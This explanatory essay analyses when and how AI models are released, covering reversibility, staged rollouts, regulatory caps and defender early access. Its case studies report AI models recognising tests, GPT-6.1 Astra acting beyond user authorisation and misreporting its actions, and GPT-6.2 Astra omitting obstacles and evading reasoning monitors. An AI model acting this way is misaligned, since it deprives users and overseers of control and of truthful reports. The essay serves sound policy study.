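This is lower than the 33 percent limit without learning, though learning doesn't make anyone worse off here. The limit is lower because the first period now causes two periods of damage but brings only one period of benefits.

The difference grows if the technology could be used for a long time. In the last column of the table, also the author's calculation, the benefits and any lasting damage continue forever, still discounted by 10 percent per period.

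| What happens if the technology is harmful | Limit over two periods | Limit with no end date |
|---|---|---|
| Society never finds out, or can't withdraw it | 33% | 33% |
| Society withdraws it and the damage stops | 49% | 83% |
| Society withdraws it but the damage continues | 29% | 26% |

Each limit is the highest chance of harm at which full adoption is better than never adopting. Trying a technology that is probably harmful can make sense if withdrawing it stops the damage, because one bad period is a small loss compared with the chance of benefiting forever. This argument fails if the damage continues after withdrawal. Someone who cites the ability to withdraw a model as a reason for early release therefore needs to say what happens to the harm afterward.

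Preparation can sometimes keep damage from becoming permanent. Gans gives the example of AI-made forgeries of historical documents and recordings, which could eventually make it impossible to tell what really happened. He suggests a library of genuine records with time stamps that nobody can alter. People could check a suspicious document against it, but only if the library existed before convincing forgeries became common.

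### The value of waiting

Waiting can be better than releasing a product now if the developer can learn whether it is safe without releasing it. Suppose a product has a 75 percent chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 100, and a 25 percent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 200. Releasing it now has an expected value of 75 − 50 = 25. Suppose also that a year's delay reduces the value of any outcome by 10 percent. If a year of research would reveal for certain whether the product was safe, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 75 = 67.5, because the developer would release it only if it was. If nobody could learn anything without releasing it, waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, and the developer would do better to release it now.

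Economists have studied such choices since at least the 1980s. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, summarizes their main conclusion that a firm that can't take back an investment should usually require more than a positive expected profit before committing, because being able to decide later has value. Tewari's own model adds the option of a pilot, which is better than waiting if the firm learns enough from it to cover its cost. Tewari is an investor, and the model is about companies deciding whether to use AI, so it doesn't include harm to other people.

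Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study the case where people learn about a technology over time even if nobody adopts it. They argue that people can gradually recognize many possible misuses without widespread use. In their model, a technology either will or won't lead to a disaster, and each year without one makes a disaster seem less likely. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back.

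The best plan is to start with the sectors where the possible damage is smallest and add the others as confidence grows. In an illustrative example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of disaster at 20 percent. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that have adopted the technology then can't switch back, and the yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, it takes about 40 years for every sector to adopt the technology if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

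In this example, the chance of disaster falls slowly under Bayes' rule, from 20 percent to 18.4 percent after two years without one, 13 percent after ten and 8 percent after twenty. A few months without a disaster are therefore very weak evidence that there won't be one, at least for dangers that may take decades to appear.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society should be slower to adopt a technology that improves faster, partly because they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage. Their example also discounts the future by 4 percent a year, which makes the present value of losses very sensitive to how fast they grow. A yearly loss that starts at $1 is worth about $71 today if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, but $500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. The future benefits are very large too, but a short delay loses little of them, while an irreversible disaster could turn them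 into losses.

The exact number of years is unreliable because it depends so heavily on a growth rate just below the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman caution that their conclusions depend on the model's assumptions. The direction of the result is more useful than the figure of 40 or 60 years. They also find that if nobody knows how large the damage might be, any chance that it is large makes a longer delay worthwhile, even when the *expected* damage is small.

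In this model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the damage it causes. They may also introduce it to sectors in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, even if the result is disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ between sectors, or a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

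### Whether a laboratory can replace release

Gans models the two kinds of learning together. The table compares the best level of first-period adoption with what it would be if nobody could learn. An optimist here expects more benefit than harm from the technology, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

| How people learn about harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
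| By using the technology | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less; pessimists may adopt more |
| In a laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt less; pessimists don't change |

Gans expects laboratory tests to work best when a product behaves the same in the laboratory as in ordinary use. Drug trials and building codes rely on this consistency. Testing is harder when the harm depends on how people respond to the product. A social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test and then change how millions of people behave. In schools, AI might discourage students at first but give them better ways to learn later, so an early test could make it look worse than it is.

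AI models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. This weakens laboratory evidence, whether it is used to justify waiting or release.

People learn nothing from a delay unless someone uses the time to investigate. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) prefers small-scale experiments to a pause in AI development, because they can reveal harm while there is still time to limit it.

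Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Suppose a medical model would save ten lives a month, and three more months of testing would reduce the chance of an error that kills 1,000 people from 5 percent to 1 percent. The delay would lead to 30 deaths but prevent an expected 40, so it would be worthwhile. If the tests reduced the chance only to 3 percent, the delay would still lead to 30 deaths but prevent an expected 20. A developer that says it is delaying for safety should be able to explain what it expects the extra time to change.

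### Testing before approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a compromise between full release and waiting. A regulator first decides whether a developer may release its model to everyone or must test it on a limited group of users. After the test, the regulator either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

In their model, a larger test is more likely to produce useful information, but each additional user adds less. If κ (kappa) is the number of users needed to learn something for certain, a smaller group of m users succeeds with probability (m/κ)^α, where α (alpha) is less than 1. With α at 0.5, a test on a quarter of κ has a 50 percent chance of success. The best number of test users is

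m = κ·[αΛN/κ]^(1/(1−α))

up to a maximum of κ. Here N is the whole population, and Λ (capital lambda) compares the expected future gain from the information with the expected net harm of giving the model to one more person now.

Suppose N is 10 million, κ is 1 million, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.05. The best test then includes 62,500 people. A developer that ignores some of the harm to others will calculate a higher Λ. If it calculates 0.1, it will include 250,000 people, four times as many.

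Guerreiro and colleagues explain why making developers pay for harm wouldn't solve this. A developer that believes its model is safe expects to pay little, so the threat of a large bill doesn't deter it. The regulator could set a tax in advance to correct for this optimism, but it would need to know what the developer really believed, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it was. Approval after a test avoids this problem because the regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs.

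When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented the paper, many people doubted that a company would limit a release in order to learn about risks to society. The researchers now cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example.

The proposal works less well for irreversible harm. The model assumes that a developer can reverse the first release and that doing so prevents further damage. If the release is irreversible, the test has no value in the model because nobody can act on the result. The model also assumes that harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users. That is reasonable for misinformation, but a single user could be enough to release a dangerous virus. For that kind of harm, who is in the test group matters more than how large it is.

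The test may also end before the harm appears. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by treating short-run harm as an imperfect guide to long-run harm. A regulator could wrongly approve a model after a test that showed little harm.

### Failures that allow no second try

Some critics of iterative deployment think the worst failures would leave no chance to apply the lesson. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that people will have to get the first dangerously capable AI right on the first try, because a failure could kill everyone. OpenAI's own list of potential harms also includes an irrecoverable loss of human thriving.

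In Gans's model, if the damage d rises from 3 to 3,000, adoption in the reversible case is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below about 0.06 percent, down from 49 percent. Even that threshold is too high, because the model assumes a second period in which society can use what it has learned. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, so his results shouldn't be used to argue for taking a risk of extinction.

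The best reply to the critics is that refusing to release a model doesn't make it safe, and laboratory tests miss problems that appear in use. In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, Altman accepts that the long-term risks are real but says the only way to address them is "to ship product and learn." A developer that never released anything might reach the most dangerous stage with little experience of how its safeguards fail.

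This reply is convincing for failures that get worse gradually. If models give slightly harmful medical advice before they give deadly advice, and somebody notices, release can provide a useful warning. The reply is much less convincing if the first clear sign of a problem is the disaster itself. A model might help thousands of people with ordinary biology questions and then help one person make a weapon. Its developer would learn very little about that danger from the earlier conversations.

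Experts disagree about how likely such disasters are. Guerreiro and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the threat to humanity, while his fellow Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton consider such fears overblown. A developer can't settle that disagreement before its next release, but it can ask what a mild version of each serious failure would look like and whether anyone would notice it. If nobody can describe a mild version, the developer has little reason to expect a warning before the serious failure.

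## Releasing in stages and keeping the power to withdraw

A warning helps only if it comes while the product still has few users and the developer can act on it. In a *staged release*, the developer gives the product to a small group first and widens access as evidence comes in. Each expansion is a separate release decision, and the developer should know more each time.

### The ordinary procedure

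Companies that run large online services release many of their changes this way. Engineers often call the first group a *canary*, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. The procedure usually goes like this:

1. Before release, the engineers choose what to measure, such as crashes, wrong results and complaints. They write down the level of each at which they will stop.
2. They move a small random share of users, perhaps 1 percent, to the new version. Everyone else stays on the old one, so the engineers can compare the two over the same days.
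3. They wait. How long depends on how rare a failure they want to be able to see.
4. If every measure stays within its limit, they move more users across, perhaps 10 percent and then everyone, and wait again after each step.
5. If a measure passes its limit, they return everyone to the old version first and look for the cause afterwards.

The limits need to be in writing before the results arrive, because the people reading the results have often spent months on the product and promised customers a date. They can easily find a harmless explanation for a 20 percent rise in complaints. They can still overrule a written limit, but they have to do it openly.

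A rollback can fail too. The new version may have saved customers' data in a format that the old one can't read, or the company may be using the old version's computers for something else. Engineers therefore rehearse by sending some users back to the old version before they need to. A rehearsal also shows how long a rollback takes; the GPT-4o rollback took about a day.

Smaller steps limit the number of failures from a fault that goes unseen in the first group, but they take longer. A fault that would cause one failure on average in that group has a 37 percent chance of causing none there and going unseen. It then causes about ten failures if the next group is ten times as large, or about three if the next group is three times as large. Going from 0.1 percent of users to all of them takes three tenfold steps or seven threefold ones. With a three-day wait before each step, that is nine days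 or 21, and the seller pays the delay cost for the extra 12 days.

### How large the first group has to be

If a failure happens in a fraction p of uses, the chance of getting through n uses without seeing it is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when

n ≈ 3/p

because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. A developer that wants a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses therefore needs about 30,000 uses. The table applies this to the earlier example of a hosted model with 10 million conversations a day, and assumes that 1 percent of them go to the new version.

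| How often the failure happens | Conversations needed | Time needed with a 1 percent group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 30 days |

Over three days, a fault that appears in one conversation in 100,000 would cause about 300 failures if everyone had the new version, and about three if only the first group had it. The expected number of failures in a group sized by this rule is always three. That is acceptable when a failure wastes ten minutes of someone's time, but nobody should use the rule to test for faults that could kill people.

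More use by the same people is not a substitute for more people. Suppose the first group has 20,000 people, and the fault appears only for people with a particular setting that one person in 10,000 uses. The chance that the group includes anyone with that setting is about 86 percent, and the developer can raise it only by adding new people, not by waiting while the same 20,000 keep using the product.

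The rule also assumes that somebody notices the failure. If users report one failure in ten, the developer needs ten times as many uses. Many faulty answers from AI models look good, so users may report far fewer.

Detecting that a new version is worse than the old one takes still more data. Suppose the old version fails once in 1,000 uses and the new one twice. In 15,000 uses, the old version would fail 15 times on average and the new one 30 times. A rule to stop the release at 22 failures would raise a false alarm about 5 percent of the time and miss the worse version about as often. With only 3,000 uses, no limit would keep both error rates near 5 percent.

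### What a small group cannot reveal

Some harm takes longer to appear than any reasonable wait between release stages. If people become dependent on a chatbot after six months, a trial of three days or even a month will look fine. A developer can partly address this by continuing to follow the first group after the wider release and leaving a random group on the old version for comparison. The first group would show the harm only a few weeks before most other users, but the developer would at least have a chance of noticing the difference.

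Other harm appears only when many people use a model, so a trial on 1 percent of users won't show it. One applicant who uses a model to write 500 job applications is a nuisance to employers, but a million such applicants could make applications useless for choosing whom to hire.

The arithmetic doesn't work for deliberate attacks, because p is not a fixed number. A trick for getting past a model's safeguards might never come up in 30,000 ordinary conversations and then work every time for someone who knows it. The first group may not include any attackers, especially if the developer invited its members, and an attacker who is in it has good reason to save the trick for the full release. The developer therefore has to pay skilled people to attack the product before each step, and record how hard they tried.

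### Limiting how fast access can widen

A developer may want to widen access faster than is good for everyone else. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask how a regulator should control the pace when it doesn't know what the developer knows. They include both learning from use, which Gans and Guerreiro et al. studied, and learning as time passes, which Acemoglu and Lensman studied.

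In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the technology is either good or bad for society. The firm decides in each period how far to scale it up, and can never scale it back down. The regulator can forbid further scaling or set any tax based on how far the firm has scaled and when. They look for the policy with the best worst case, the one that leaves society best off if the firm's private information and motives are as unfavourable as possible.

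The answer is for the regulator to cap how much the firm can scale up in each period, and to revise the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. The firm can scale up to that level without paying any tax.

In Gans's simple example of irreversible adoption, with a 25 percent chance of harm, the best plan for society was to start with 78 percent of users and expand to 100 percent if no warning came. The cap would therefore be 78 percent in the first period. It would hold back a firm that bears only half of the damage, because that firm would rather start with everyone. If the firm privately learns that the technology is certainly harmful, it loses money even after passing on half the damage, so it chooses to stop, which the cap allows.

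The proof is similar. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can beat the regulator's own plan. If the firm knows more and still goes slower than the cap, it must see a reason for caution. A firm that cares less about harm than society does will slow down only when that is good for society too.

Because of the guarantee, the firm in Gans's example has to leave out 22 percent of users in the first period even if it privately learns that the technology is certainly safe, and those users lose the benefit.

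Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the number of possible scales is finite, this cap is the only policy the regulator is guaranteed never to want to abandon halfway. With a more complicated scheme of taxes, the regulator could reach a point where a different policy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. The firm could foresee the change of policy and act to influence it.

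The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Scaling up is irreversible.** This fits published weights. It's too strict for a hosted model, since its developer can cut the number of users again, so the best cap for a hosted model is probably looser.
- **The firm knows at least as much as the regulator.** If outside researchers know of a danger that the firm has missed, the firm's decision to go slowly or quickly tells the regulator less.
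- **The firm feels the harm less than society does, or gains more.** A monopolist that releases too late doesn't fit, and a cap wouldn't speed it up.
- **The regulator can measure the scale and enforce the cap.** It also has to know what is at stake for society, or it can't work out its own plan.

Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to let a bad technology become a good one as people develop remedies, which they assume is harder once the technology is in wide use. A cap is still the best policy in their sense, but waiting now gives people time to develop remedies as well as producing evidence.

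The same idea could work inside a company. A safety team could set each month's cap, and the product team would be free to go slower. The safety team would need the authority to enforce the cap and its own access to the results.

### Giving defenders the model first

A developer can also choose who gets a model first. Landolt and colleagues compare three policies for a model that is good at finding security faults: releasing it to everyone at once, giving it only to defenders for a while, and keeping it from everyone.

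Their model has three players: an AI developer, an attacker and a defender. The developer moves first and sets the *window*, the number of weeks for which only the defender has the new AI model. The attacker and defender then run the race between attack and patch described earlier. Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the last week to find each side's best moves, repeat this for every possible window, and pick the window with the highest payoff for the developer.

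Each step has a fixed chance of success per week, which depends on the AI model. With Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the chance of finding a given fault is 31 percent a week, so finding it takes 1/0.31, or about 3.2 weeks on average. Adding up the average times for the steps gives the totals in this table, which leaves out attacks derived from patches.

| AI model | Weeks until the attacker is ready | Weeks until the defender's patch is out |
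|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

On these rates, the defender is slightly ahead when both sides use GPT-4o, although Landolt and colleagues describe the attacker as the faster side. The attacker is ahead from Opus 4.5 onward, and the lead grows to about three weeks with Mythos Preview. The defender has more steps, and no model speeds up the last one, which is users installing the patch. That takes another nine weeks after the patch comes out.

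If only the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still uses Opus 4.6, the patch is out after 10.2 weeks and the attack is ready after 11.7. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the attacker does about 7.6 weeks' worth of damage with equal access, but about 3.1 if the defender has early access. One week's worth is the damage done in a week when every copy is unpatched.

The full model allows for luck and for attacks derived from patches. When the attacker and defender both move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks rise from 0.27 to 0.34 per week, and the defender is only slightly better off. When the two sides are competing over two faults, the best window for giving the defender Mythos Preview first is 24 weeks, which brings attacks back down to 0.27 per week. Withholding Mythos Preview from everyone gives the defender no lead, and so no benefit.

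The developer's payoff is

defender's welfare − (delay cost per week × weeks in the window)

In the main example, a week's delay costs the developer 0.05, where 1 is the damage one completely unpatched fault does in a week. A 24-week window costs 1.2 and improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate release. As the weekly cost rises, the best window gets shorter, until the developer does best to release to everyone immediately. A bigger jump in ability from one model to the next makes a longer window worthwhile.

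These numbers are uncertain because Landolt and colleagues chose the delay cost themselves and got the weekly chances by asking GPT-5.1 to play five kinds of security expert and estimate them from test results. When they varied the estimates within the range over which the five simulated experts disagreed, early access for defenders remained the best policy in 80 to 95 percent of cases, which makes that conclusion more reliable than the figure of 168 days.

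A larger problem is that the developer in this model cares about the defender's losses as much as its own delay cost. A developer that cared only about its own sales would choose no window. Landolt and colleagues accept that a real developer may pick a window too short for society, and they leave how to correct this to later work.

### What early access to Mythos Preview achieved

Anthropic's Project Glasswing staged the release of Mythos Preview by giving trusted defenders access first. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a multi-step simulated break-in from start to finish, so attackers would have wanted it too. Before the public release, Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 faults in Firefox, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

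Attackers with a similar model can no longer use those 271 faults against an updated copy of Firefox, though nobody knows how many they would have found. Firefox is also a favorable case, because Mozilla writes the patches itself and most copies install them automatically. A hospital that runs old software from a supplier outside the program benefits much less from the head start.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights after 143 days, so the head start also ended before the 168 days recommended under Landolt and colleagues' model, which includes only one developer. With several developers, the head start lasts only until the first of them releases a comparable AI model to everyone, so a developer that plans for 24 weeks may get 20.

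### Staging by user and by ability

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It published four sizes, from the smallest in February to the largest in November, and watched for misuse between releases. It could have withheld the remaining versions at any point, but it could not have recalled those already published.

People still disagree about what OpenAI should have learned from GPT-2. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at the company, objects to its later account of GPT-2. He thinks that account pushes OpenAI toward releasing models unless there is overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. The disagreement is over what to do when the evidence is unclear. A developer can decide this before a staged release begins, for example by choosing to stay at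 the current stage if results are unclear.

In June 2026 OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6 (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the company first gave the model to roughly 20 partners because the US government had asked it to stagger the release while federal agencies evaluated the model. By the 3/p rule, 20 partners are too few to reliably reveal a problem that affects fewer than about one organization in seven. Each partner may have had many users, and government evaluators were also testing the model, but a group that small is better for getting detailed reports than for finding rare failures.

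The next release had stages for abilities as well as for users. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "critical" ability in computer security. The company expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. On September 3 it released the model to a limited set of organizations, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the strongest security abilities for a small group of testers and planned to give defenders access next. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that Anthropic and Google also reserve their most capable security versions for vetted users.

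A few days between releasing the model to organizations and releasing it to paying customers is long enough to catch failures that happen in one use in 10,000, if there are enough users and they notice. It's too short to catch almost anything else. OpenAI had also tested the model in a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its own programmers' work. If a kind of failure never appeared in those tasks, it probably happens in fewer than one task in 18,000, provided that customers' tasks are similar and the model behaves the same way outside the simulation.

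Outside testers can make up another stage. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for a later model:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio gets access to the model |
| October 30 | It sends OpenAI its first findings |
| November 6 | It gets updated versions |
| November 13 | It delivers its final report |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases the model |

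SecureBio tested versions of OpenAI's product with some safeguards switched off. With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. The complete product had refused them throughout, so testing only that would have missed the weakness. The final report came four days before release, which would have left little time for another fix.

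### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as planned. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor both in tests of whether it stayed within what the user had authorized and in tests of whether it reported its actions truthfully. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model would push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe, and that it wasn't always honest about what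 it had or hadn't done.

Part of the cause was that OpenAI had been trying to make its models less lazy, and GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and keeping it from giving up too easily. An overall score that combined the two might have gone up.

OpenAI stopped before any customer had the model, so nobody lost anything they relied on, and the company could go on selling GPT-6 Astra. It was also under unusual pressure. A week earlier it had paused training of its most advanced models after its agents had exceeded their instructions, and AI executives were due to meet the president the next day. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it had no earlier model to sell and nobody was watching. Neither Beaumont nor Pearl reports a numerical limit that the model had failed to meet,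 so it is hard for outsiders to check whether the next model met the same limit.

Other releases went ahead. On October 7, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on updated versions of those two models. On October 26, it published a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, 50 days after the cancellation.

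*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's safety report on the new model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the two problems that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, though the tests may not be the same and the new problem may be milder. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores are a bad sign here, because as models improve, the tests become less reliable and the models' work becomes more demanding.

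So the cancellation kept one faulty version away from users, and the 50 days produced a partial repair at best. Comparing each model only with the last one also lets small steps add up, as they can with open weights. A developer therefore needs at least one limit that stays the same across releases.

### Waymo's partial withdrawal

Waymo's driverless cars already carry the public, so withdrawing them interrupts a service. On November 11, 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year.

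Waymo kept its cars running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Because it could withdraw one kind of driving without stopping the rest, the pause cost much less than a complete shutdown would have. Companies are more likely to withdraw a service when they can afford to. An AI developer can prepare for a similar partial withdrawal by making it possible to switch off a single ability, such as web browsing, while the model keeps answering questions.

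The company's safety record was good by the usual measure. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But an average over all those miles mostly reflects ordinary traffic, and driving into a closed construction zone without hitting anyone doesn't count as an injury crash. A seller that widens access because of one good average can miss a situation its product handles badly. A second pause in one year also raises the question of what evidence justified ending the first.

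Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by the end of November, and one of them had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A seller with no patch can protect people only by limiting where or how they use the product.

### Questions to answer before each widening

| Question | Sign that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| What result would stop the release? | Someone changes the limit after seeing the results, or every limit compares the product only with its last version |
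| Has the current group had enough uses to show a failure of that rarity? | It has had fewer than 3/p uses, or a few heavy users account for most of them |
| Would anyone notice the failure? | Staff plant a known failure and nobody reports it |
| Does the next group resemble this one? | The next step adds new languages, new tools or customers with different work |
| Has anybody skilled tried to cause the failure on purpose? | The testers saw only the complete product, or their report arrives too late for a repair |
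| Which harms take longer to appear than the wait between steps? | Nobody is still following the first group |
| What will defenders do with their head start? | Patches are ready but few users have installed them, or a competitor has released a similar model |
| How long would a rollback take? | The last rehearsal used an older version, or large customers say they would refuse to switch back |
| Can the seller withdraw one part of the product? | The only choice is between leaving everything on and turning everything off |
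| Would a withdrawal end the harm? | People could keep copies of the product or of what it made |
| Who can stop the release? | That person also has to meet the launch date |
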